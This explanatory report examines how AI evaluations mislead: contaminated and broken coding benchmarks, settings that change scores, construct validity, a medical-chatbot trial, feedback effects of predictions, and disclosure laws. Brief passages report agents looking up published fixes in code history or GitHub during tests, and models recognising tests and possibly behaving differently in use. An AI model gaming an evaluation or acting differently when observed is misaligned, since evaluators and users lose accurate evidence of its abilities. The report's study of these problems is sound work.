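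These examples show that all three models had trained on some of the tasks. OpenAI does not say how many tasks were affected or estimate how many points the models gained.

Two months later, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. A model with that score fails about 30 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 with serious faults. It may have memorised the published fixes. It may also have been good at predicting what a project's programmers would do. OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so some may be solvable this way.

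Anthropic argues that memorisation does not explain its new model's improvement. It had another model compare each fix with the published one and estimate the probability that the new model's fix came from memory. At a strict setting, Anthropic removed 8% to 15% of the tasks from each of three versions of SWE-bench. The new model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, initially 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, shrank by at most 3.5 points. This is good evidence that the new model is better than the old one, but weaker evidence that its score of 93.9% is accurate. The check looks mainly for copied code and comments, so it could miss a model that remembers only the name of a parameter.

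#### The replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test set from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks. OpenAI had found some contamination there too, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete solution. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026 (date from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents working with a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249. Some of the faults make scores too high. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass.

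Some agents had also found the solutions during the test. Programmers' tools keep a record of every change to the code, which can include the later fix. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that some agents looked up fixes in this record or on GitHub. CAIS hid the record and blocked GitHub's addresses, but warns that stronger models may find other ways to get the fixes.

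The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June for this reason. After the company replaced it with a different test, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

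OpenAI asked for new benchmarks written by experienced programmers specifically for testing, but did not name a second replacement. SWE-bench Verified is still in use. Anthropic reported a score of 95.5% on it for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, according to a table by R&D World (2026). The research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark "flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, and runs only the 484 tasks that it has validated on its own systems.

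### Open and secret tests

Because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were public, OpenAI's engineers could find the faulty tests, but models could also memorise the solutions. Keeping a test secret prevents models from being trained on it, but readers then have to take its owner's word that the questions are sound and the marking is fair.

Testers have been keeping more of their questions and answers secret. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that 60% of its Intelligence Index, an average over nine tests, now came from tests with private questions or withheld answers. One of them is FrontierCode 2.0, a set of 132 private programming tasks from Cognition, which also makes a coding agent. Outsiders can't check whether FrontierCode's tests are as faulty as those in SWE-bench Verified.

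The FrontierCode tasks are private, but they come from open-source software, so the original fixes may be online. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* states that agents have internet access during the test and score zero on a task if checks find that they looked up the original fix. These checks can't detect a fix that the model learned in training.

To test a model that runs on a company's computers, a tester also has to send the company the questions. Zhang and colleagues thought that companies do not usually train on such questions, but in case this was wrong, they kept back a few finished problems that were not used in GSM1k.

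They also promised to publish GSM1k in June 2025, or earlier if three open models of different origins reached 95% on it. Delaying release keeps the questions secret while the scores matter and lets outsiders inspect the questions later. By then, people may already have acted on scores from a faulty test.

Rotating tests replace their questions regularly, so that most are newer than the models being tested. This takes constant work and makes scores from different dates hard to compare. Artificial Analysis changed the main programming test in its coding index three times between May and November 2026. An agent's score in that index could therefore rise or fall without any change in the agent.

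A tester can also publish part of a test and keep the rest private. Artificial Analysis does this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and chose the public questions so that models get similar results on both parts. Readers can use the public part to see what kind of question the test contains. If a later model does much better on the public part than on the private one, its training data probably included the public questions.

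### The settings behind a score

Even when a model has not seen the test questions and does not recognise them, readers cannot tell from its name alone how it was set up for the test. The same model can work with or without tools, reason briefly or at length, and run inside different agent software (the program that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results). The figures below come from R&D World's table, Artificial Analysis, CAIS and Anthropic.

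| Model and test | Change in the settings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam | No tools → tools | 41.4% → 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index | Low effort → maximum effort | 35 → 58 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini on SWE-bench Pro | Terminus-2 → Codex as the agent software | 38.3% → 50.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 on BrowseComp | One agent → several agents | 88.0% → 93.3% |
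| Claude Mythos Preview on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Original version → corrected tasks and a four-hour limit | 82% → 92.1% |

These differences are large enough to reverse a ranking. At low effort, Claude Opus 5.5 scored below the 36 points that Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, reached at maximum effort. The extra effort raises the cost of Opus 5.5 from $0.98 to $10.04 per task.

Agent software can have the same effect. When CAIS ran both models on SWE-bench Pro with Terminus-2, which provides only a command line, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%. In the companies' own reported results, GPT-5.4 led by 57.7% to 53.4%. A uniform setup makes comparison cleaner, but it can understate the performance of a model that customers will use with better-suited software.

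A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets at each task and how the tester combines the results. Suppose a model gets three independent attempts at each task, with a 70% chance of success each time. Its average score is 70%. It scores 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% if one success is enough (pass@3), but 0.7³ = 34.3% if all three attempts must succeed. A model that always solves the same 70% of the tasks and never solves the others scores 70% on all three measures.

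In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test with 161 questions about scientific images, models with similar pass@3 rates differed in how consistently they answered correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon was the most consistent, answering 103 questions (64%) correctly in all three attempts. A user who asks only once would benefit from that consistency, which pass@3 does not measure.

Some scores include the work of a second model. When a model refuses a task on safety grounds, for example because the task involves finding security holes, some coding agents switch to another model to finish it. Artificial Analysis scores the result like any other. It describes each row of its coding index as an agent variant rather than a model, and the index lists different reasoning settings separately.

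Recent models often identify prompts as likely tests, and their written reasoning sometimes shows this. A model that behaves honestly or cautiously in a test may therefore behave differently in use, even if the test questions were not in its training data.

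## From the test score to results in use

Hospitals and lenders compare test scores to decide which system to use. This helps them only if the higher-scoring system would also do the job better, which depends on the test's construct validity. A model may score well on new, correctly labelled questions that it does not recognise as a test, and still do worse in use than its score suggested because the test left out part of the job.

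### Checking a measure

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow methods from the social sciences to check measures of this kind. They use the term "construct" for a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness. To measure a construct, a developer has to choose something observable to stand in for it, which requires assumptions. For example, many American school districts rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, which assumes that good teaching raises those scores.

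One check is reliability, which means that a measure gives similar results when it is repeated and nothing has changed. A New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. In Britain, software for the Universal Credit benefit added up a claimant's wages over a one-month window that began with the claim. Two monthly wages of £1,000, paid on 30 March and 29 April, could fall into the same window, and the software then counted the claimant's earnings as £2,000 a month. The developers could have found the fault by rerunning the calculation with a different start date.

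A measure can also be wrong in the same way every time, so Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity. Most of the examples below are theirs.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Measured by income, a chief executive has a higher social position than a barista |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole quality and nothing else? | COMPAS, a program that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest as a new crime, so it includes false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest |
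| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures? | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | The cost of a patient's care reflects access to doctors as well as illness |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Black and white patients with the same predicted cost were not equally ill |
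| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers have good reason to believe? | People with low incomes tend to have worse health, but students from wealthy families do not |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | A district that dismisses teachers by their scores may lose good ones |

A held-out test can't replace these checks, because it scores the model on the same label used in training. The hospital algorithm that used cost in place of need would have passed such a test.

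### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well developers of language-model benchmarks had done such checks. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 articles introducing benchmarks, drawn from the proceedings of six leading conferences, and found at least one weakness in almost every article.

| Finding | Share of the articles |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
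| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Use invented tasks, at least in part | 40.7% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Nearly half of the definitions covered qualities whose meaning people dispute, such as harmlessness. Two benchmarks for harmlessness can therefore rank the same models differently even if neither contains a mistake.

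Many benchmark developers also used questions that were easy to get. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how the model would handle an engineer's figures. Other benchmarks test a second skill by accident. About a fifth require answers in a structured format such as JSON, so a model may lose the point for a correct answer in the wrong format.

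The percentages are approximate, since two reviewers of the same article often disagreed. Their agreement averaged 0.52 across 46 articles, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the figure for realistic settings would have to be far off to change the conclusion that most developers publish no comparison between their test and conditions closer to actual use.

### Medical advice for the public

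Andrew Bean also led a trial that made such a comparison. Language models do very well on medical licensing exams, and health services are considering them as a first point of contact for patients. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models help people with no medical training.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student gets a terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best response to each from five options ranging from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK imagined themselves in one or two of the scenarios, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join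 a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually that of the National Health Service. Each of the four groups supplied 600 answers.

The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models, with no person in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
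| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Participant names one in the final answer | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | 47% |
| Model alone chooses the best response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Participant chooses the best response | about 43% | about 43% | about 43% | about 43% |

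The control group's 47% comes from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, a news report on the trial. People who used a chatbot were significantly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition and no better at deciding what to do. A health service that chose a model for its 95% score would have given patients a tool less useful than a search engine.

The first three rows show where the information was lost. On average, a relevant condition came up in 95% of cases when the model had the full scenario, but in only 69% of the conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out important symptoms, and the missing details came up later in only seven of those. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly.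 The model told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The score fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so they did little better than they would have by picking at random from the model's suggestions. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, which favours longer lists.

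The 95% was also measured under favourable conditions. Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg quoted by heise, finds it somewhat misleading to say that the models did better "alone", because people with experience of language models probably wrote the prompts. The models were given a complete description by doctors, which no patient at home has.

Two tests without human participants would not have predicted this result. The first scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. The second test replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

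The participants were not ill, and real patients might describe their symptoms more fully, or less fully if frightened. All three models are also more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether people using them would do better too.

### Later trials with newer models

Google researchers have since tested whether having the model interview the patient remedies the first loss. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five chatbots. One was Gemini 2.0 Flash with no instruction except to keep to health topics. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses and were on average 27.6% more accurate. A list counted as accurate if its five entries included the diagnosis that the participant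 later reported getting from a doctor. Chatbots with a doctor's standard questions reached 77.5% accuracy and those that chose their own questions reached 72.1%, a difference that chance could explain.

This supports the Oxford team's view that patients leave out details they don't know are important. The study did not measure the second loss, because it scored the chatbot's list and not what the participants concluded or did. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether people would have done better with a search engine. Only 1,228 participants, or 9%, reported a doctor's diagnosis, and the accuracy for the other 91% is unknown.

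*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a trial of chatbots that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The trial was offered to 5,960 American adults. Clinicians rated conversations with two specially designed chatbots as more comprehensive than those with a basic one, and about equally safe. Users of the specially designed chatbots more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. They reported this before the appointment, though, and may have felt better prepared than they were.

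The closest counterpart to the Oxford trial is *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registered trial with 6,360 participants that ended in July 2025. According to its entry on Veeva, a site that lists clinical trials, it randomly assigned people to DeepSeek or a search engine and asked them to diagnose common illnesses and decide what care they needed. Its results would be direct evidence of whether a newer model helps people more than a search engine does.

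### Code that passes its tests

Software developers can compare an automated test with the judgement of the people who would use the result. SWE-bench Verified uses only automated tests, but in practice a maintainer responsible for the project reads each change and decides whether to accept it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) as they normally would, without telling them who or what had written each one. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the PRs that had passed the tests. Some PRs did not fix the fault or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

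Maintainers also disagree with one another. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the benchmark score was 35 points higher than the maintainers' score before this correction and 24 points higher after it, with a standard error of 2.7 points for the corrected gap. The correction assumes that maintainers are as unpredictable about AI-written code as about human code.

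METR also assumed that maintainers would refuse any change that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit found that many tests in this benchmark reject working fixes, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption. But when METR had maintainers review 31 failing changes across 27 tasks, the maintainers found a wrongly rejected fix for only one task.

The tests also missed a difference between models. METR's sample included 61 passing changes from GPT-5 and 60 from Claude Opus 4, so the two looked equally good on the tests, but the maintainers found the quality of GPT-5's code substantially worse. A company that must maintain the code for years would care about that difference, while someone who needs a script for one afternoon might not.

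The models had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after a maintainer's comments. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. The result concerns how to interpret the benchmark, on which a score of 60% did not mean that a project could expect ready-to-use fixes for 60% of its faults.

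### When treatment changes the outcome

When people act on a model's predictions, they change the data used to check it. Suppose 100 of a hospital's patients would deteriorate without early treatment. A model flags 80 of them, and early treatment prevents deterioration in half of those. The hospital's records then contain 60 deteriorations, 40 of them flagged. An analyst using these records will calculate a sensitivity of 40/60, or 67%, though the model flagged 80% of the original 100 patients.

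In general, if the model's true sensitivity is s and treatment prevents a share r of the deteriorations it flags,

measured sensitivity = s(1 − r) / (1 − sr)

The model appears to perform worse as the treatment becomes more effective. If treatment saved 90% of the flagged patients, the measured sensitivity would be 8/28, or 29%, and if it saved all of them, it would be zero. The measured PPV also falls. With 120 false alerts, the PPV would be 80/200 = 40% if nobody acted on the alerts, but the PPV calculated from the records is 40/200 = 20%, because the 40 patients saved by treatment are counted as false alerts.

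A measured sensitivity of 67% could equally come from a model that finds 67% of the cases, combined with a treatment that has no effect. A hospital can't tell from the records alone whether this is the case or the model is saving 40 patients, so it might switch off a model that is helping.

### Performative and self-fulfilling predictions

Researchers call a prediction performative when making it changes what it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a change in the data caused by the model's own release. An ordinary test estimates the average error on a fixed population. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) discusses a measure called performative risk, which is the average error on the data that arises once the model is in use:

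PR(θ) = average of loss(z, θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, and D(θ) is the population that results when people use a model with those settings. A test set collected before release comes from a different population.

The patients in the hospital example made the model's predictions false, but acting on a prediction can also make it come true. Suppose a hospital stops giving intensive treatment to patients who a model predicts will die. Of 100 such patients, 60 would die with the treatment and 90 without it. Withholding it therefore raises the share of correct predictions from 60% to 90% while causing 30 more deaths. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes this danger. A lender can produce a milder version by charging risky applicants more interest, which makes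 it harder for them to repay.

People may also change their own data to get a different decision from a model. An applicant who learns that she would get the loan if she had less credit card debt may pay the debt off, which makes her a safer borrower, or move it to an account the lender can't see, which doesn't make her any safer. The survey treats both as cases of performative prediction.

Retraining on new data does not necessarily help. Suppose 60% of a group of patients would deteriorate under ordinary care. Nurses check on patients more often when the predicted risk is higher, so with a prediction of p, the share who deteriorate is 0.6 − 0.5p. A model trained on old records predicts 60%, the nurses check often, and only 30% deteriorate. Retrained on these results, the model predicts 30%, the nurses check less often, and 45% deteriorate. After more rounds of retraining, the prediction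 settles at 40%, which matches the outcome.

At that point the prediction is accurate, but ten more patients in every hundred deteriorate than when the prediction was much too high. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that it is always possible to find accurate predictions efficiently, however they influence events, and shows that they are often undesirable. Accuracy in use is therefore a poor goal by itself where predictions affect outcomes. A powerful company might even achieve accuracy by steering people towards what it predicted. *When Predictions Shape Reality* notes that such companies can steer people towards more profitable behaviour.

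### Measuring after release

An organisation can start with silent running, in which it hides the model's scores from staff and compares the scores with what happens to the patients. Two of the research teams that tested the second sepsis model did this. In the hospital example, silent running would give the correct sensitivity of 80%, since nobody acts on the flags. It also reveals faults that a test on old records can hide, such as laboratory results that reach the model hours late. The hospital can also count the alerts before staff have to respond to them. Doctors still treat patients on their own judgement, so the 80% applies to patients who deteriorate despite existing care.

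Running a model silently cannot show whether its alerts would benefit anyone. Staff might ignore them, or the treatment might come too late. The Oxford trial's models did well on their own, and their weakness appeared only when people used them. A silent period also has to be short if the model seems good, because the hospital is withholding warnings about patients at risk.

In a randomised rollout, the hospital shows alerts for a random group of patients and compares outcomes for all patients with and without alerts. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients and 10% would deteriorate without alerts. About 100 patients deteriorate in the group without alerts and 60 in the group with them, a difference of four percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.4). If the model also silently scores the group without alerts, the hospital learns that the true sensitivity is 80%. About 80 flagged patients deteriorate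 in that group and 40 in the other, so the hospital can estimate that treatment prevents half of the deteriorations among flagged patients.

Nurses who see alerts for some patients may start to treat others differently. Hospitals can avoid this by randomising whole wards, or the dates on which wards start to use the model, but patients on the same ward have much in common, which widens the confidence interval. If the trial finds no benefit, the comparison alone does not show whether the model, the staff's response or the treatment was at fault. The Oxford researchers had to read conversations to find out where their trial had gone wrong. A trial's result also describes only one version of the model at one time.

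If experts can determine the right answer by examining a case, an organisation can have them label a random sample of cases. Suppose a bank's model flags 300 of 10,000 payments as fraud. Investigators check 150 of the flagged payments and find 60 frauds, which suggests about 120 in all. They also check 485 of the 9,700 unflagged payments and find four frauds, which suggests that the model missed about 80. The estimated sensitivity is 120/200, or 60%.

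If the bank checked only flagged payments, it could calculate the PPV but would not learn about the frauds it missed. Even with the second sample, the estimate depends so heavily on those four cases that chance variation in their number alone gives a range of roughly 37% to 85%. Narrowing it would require investigators to read thousands more ordinary payments. Expert labels also can't recover an outcome that never occurred. For example, an expert can't tell from a treated patient's file whether the patient would have deteriorated without treatment.

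In recurring local validation, each site repeats the test on its own recent cases, at fixed intervals and whenever the software or workflow changes. This can detect a decline that a single test before release would miss, and it gives each hospital its own results instead of an average. The health systems that used the second sepsis model needed very different thresholds, and none could have found its own from another's test.

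However, the check relies on recorded outcomes. In the hospital example, sensitivity would appear to drop from 80% to 67% as soon as the alerts went live, and retraining the model on those records would lower its scores for the kind of patient that treatment saves. Small sites also get erratic results. With 12 deteriorations a month, a sensitivity of 80% has a standard error of nearly 12 points. A hospital that investigates every month whose result falls outside the 95% range has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing has changed.

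A site can keep the alerts from affecting its later checks by continuing to hide the scores of a small random share of cases. A shop that recommends products can do this indefinitely at little cost, but a hospital would have to withhold warnings from some patients even after its randomised rollout had shown that the alerts save lives.

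## What developers are asked or obliged to disclose

A hospital can test a model on its own patients after installing it, but until then it has to rely on what the developer discloses. Journals and professional bodies ask for some of this information, and a growing number of laws require it.

### Model cards and research checklists

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), and Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, a guide to documenting machine learning, lists the card's fields. Two newer checklists are for researchers. TRIPOD+AI (2024) has 27 items for studies of models that predict a patient's present or future health. REFORMS (2024) has 32 questions for any science that uses machine learning. Kapoor and Narayanan helped write REFORMS, which covers leakage,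 as do their model info sheets.

| Choice | Model card | TRIPOD+AI | REFORMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Datasets and the reason for choosing them | Source, setting, dates and eligibility | Source and whether they represent the population |
| Split | No field | How the data were divided | Separation, duplicates and related cases |
| Label | No separate field | Definition of the outcome and how it was assessed | Definition of the outcome |
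| Metric | Measures and thresholds | Measures and thresholds, with reasons | Measures, with reasons |
| Chance variation | How it was estimated | Confidence intervals | Uncertainty estimates and statistical tests |
| Groups | Results for single and combined groups | Results for key groups | No separate question |

A model card has no field for how the developer split the data into training and test sets, so a developer could complete every field and still report the near-perfect score from the forty-person example. Partnership on AI therefore recommends describing how the developer constructed the test set and whether they drew a new one each time they trained the model. The card does have a field for training data, but according to its instructions, the details "may not be possible to provide in practice". Without those details, a reader can't check whether the training data overlaps with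 the test set.

None of the three formats has an item for how many times the developer scored models on the same test set. REFORMS comes closest, since it requires researchers to describe all the models they trained. The formats also have no item that directly covers whether the results count patients or predictions, the choice that changed the AUROC at Tufts from 0.86 to 0.62.

Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *DC-Check* that model cards are also limited because developers write them after building the model. Their own checklist has developers consider splits, metrics and subgroups beforehand. If a team discovers only at the end that all its data came from one hospital, it can do no more than disclose this limitation.

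### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes much of this a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants or rates people's creditworthiness. The lender's model would count as high-risk.

Under Article 10, training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the people and setting the system is intended for. Developers must look for biases and gaps and state what they assume the data measure. For example, a company that used cost as a proxy for health need would have to write that assumption down.

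Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the developer must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe any foreseeable circumstances that could change the accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups and information about the datasets. Annex IV lists the contents of a much longer technical file.

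| Recipient | Information |
|---|---|
| Public | An entry in an EU database with the system's purpose, a brief description of its inputs and logic, and usually the instructions for use |
| Customer | The instructions for use, including the declared accuracy |
| Authority, on request | The technical file: test procedures, main characteristics of the test data, reasons for the metrics, accuracy for particular groups, and signed and dated test reports |

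Authorities can also demand the datasets themselves when they need them to check compliance. The public database entry omits the instructions for systems used in policing, migration and border control. The database mainly covers stand-alone systems, so it excludes most AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

These articles do not set a minimum score or prescribe a metric. The lender's vendor could declare a specificity of 90% in the instructions and omit the PPV of 40%, as long as it could justify that choice in the technical file. The Act defines test data as data for an "independent evaluation" of the system but does not specify whether a random split of repeat customers' loans is independent enough.

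Harmonised standards are supposed to supply such details. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a developer who follows that standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The standards were late. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the high-risk rules were postponed partly to give companies access to standards and guidelines before the rules apply.

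The postponement is part of Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until December 2027, the lender's vendor has no duty under these articles to declare anything.

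### Medical devices in the United States

To sell many medical devices that use AI, companies in the United States need approval or clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asked companies to show that their test data were independent of the training data and represented the intended patients. It also asked them to explain how they established the right answers and to report results by subgroup with confidence intervals. The guidance calls this final test "validation".

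The public sees only a summary, which the company usually writes. Wu, Wu and colleagues examined the summaries of 130 AI devices from 2015 to 2020 in *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021). They found that:

- 126 devices had been tested only on data collected in the past;
- 93 summaries reported no test at more than one site;
- 59 did not give the number of cases, and the median among the other 71 was 300;
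- only 17 mentioned performance in demographic groups.

If a tenth of 300 patients have the disease, a sensitivity of 90% is based on 30 people, and its 95% confidence interval extends about 11 percentage points either way.

A later review, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024), covered 692 devices authorised up to 2023. It found that 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the test and 46.1% gave detailed performance results. The FDA may have seen figures that the companies left out of the summaries, so these gaps do not prove that the tests weren't done. But a hospital choosing between two devices has only the summaries and whatever the vendors tell it. The 2025 draft suggests adding a model card to the summaries.

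### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 requires employers in New York City to have an independent auditor check certain hiring software for bias every year, and to publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The law covers tools whose output is the only basis for a decision, counts for more than any other criterion, or is used to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

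The main published figure is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the rule in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines it as

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The rule includes an invented example with 2,571 applicants, from which these rows come:

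| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no such limit, and an employer may keep using a tool with any ratio unless another law forbids it. The ratio is also unstable for small groups. In the last row, it would be 0.90 if one more woman had been selected. Auditors may leave out the ratio for groups that, like this one, make up less than 2% of the data.

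If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. An employer that interviews only the top tenth uses a very different cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is then 1.00. If the 20 highest scorers are 16 men and four women, the employer interviews 16% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

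Neither version of the ratio requires a label, so the audit does not measure whether the tool picks good employees. Software that chose at random would have ratios close to 1.

#### The data behind the ratios

Audits must use historical data, meaning records of the tool's actual use. Several employers may pool their records, and an employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), adds that the employers do not need to have been hiring for the same type of job.

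Pooling data across employers can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose one employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.6. Other employers using the same tool select 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled ratio is 48%/50%, or 0.96, and all the employers, including the first, can publish it.

When there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use "test data", the rule's term for other data. The city has not defined statistical significance for this purpose. Its only requirement for test data is that the summary must explain where the data came from.

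Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. Three quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data; the researchers could not tell which the other 9% used. In at least one case, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, which would put about half of every group above the median regardless of how the real tool scores people.

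A different problem affected far more audits. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and some employers lacked this information for most of their applicants. The city does not let auditors infer it. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated how far the missing people could change each group's selection rate. If a group has A known applicants, of whom S were selected, and x applicants are unknown, the rate lies between

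S/(A + x) and (S + x)/(A + x)

In the city's example, 250 people have an unknown sex or race. If all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants would be between 27% (170/640) and 66% (420/640), depending on how many of the 250 were selected. Dividing by the white rate of 52% gives an impact ratio between 0.51 and 1.27, compared with the published 0.84.

In the audits that disclosed how many applicants' groups were unknown, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 if those applicants all belonged to one group. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely. When they assumed that those applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%. Even without allowing for missing data, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

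Some summaries also broke the rule's explicit requirements. Employers must publish the date they began using the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find it in 86% of the audits. In 54%, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate.

#### Compliance and enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that their managers rely on it too little for the law to apply. Outsiders can't check that decision, so they can't count the employers that don't comply.

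Employers with poor results also have a reason not to publish them. A low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, while the penalty for having no audit is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results.

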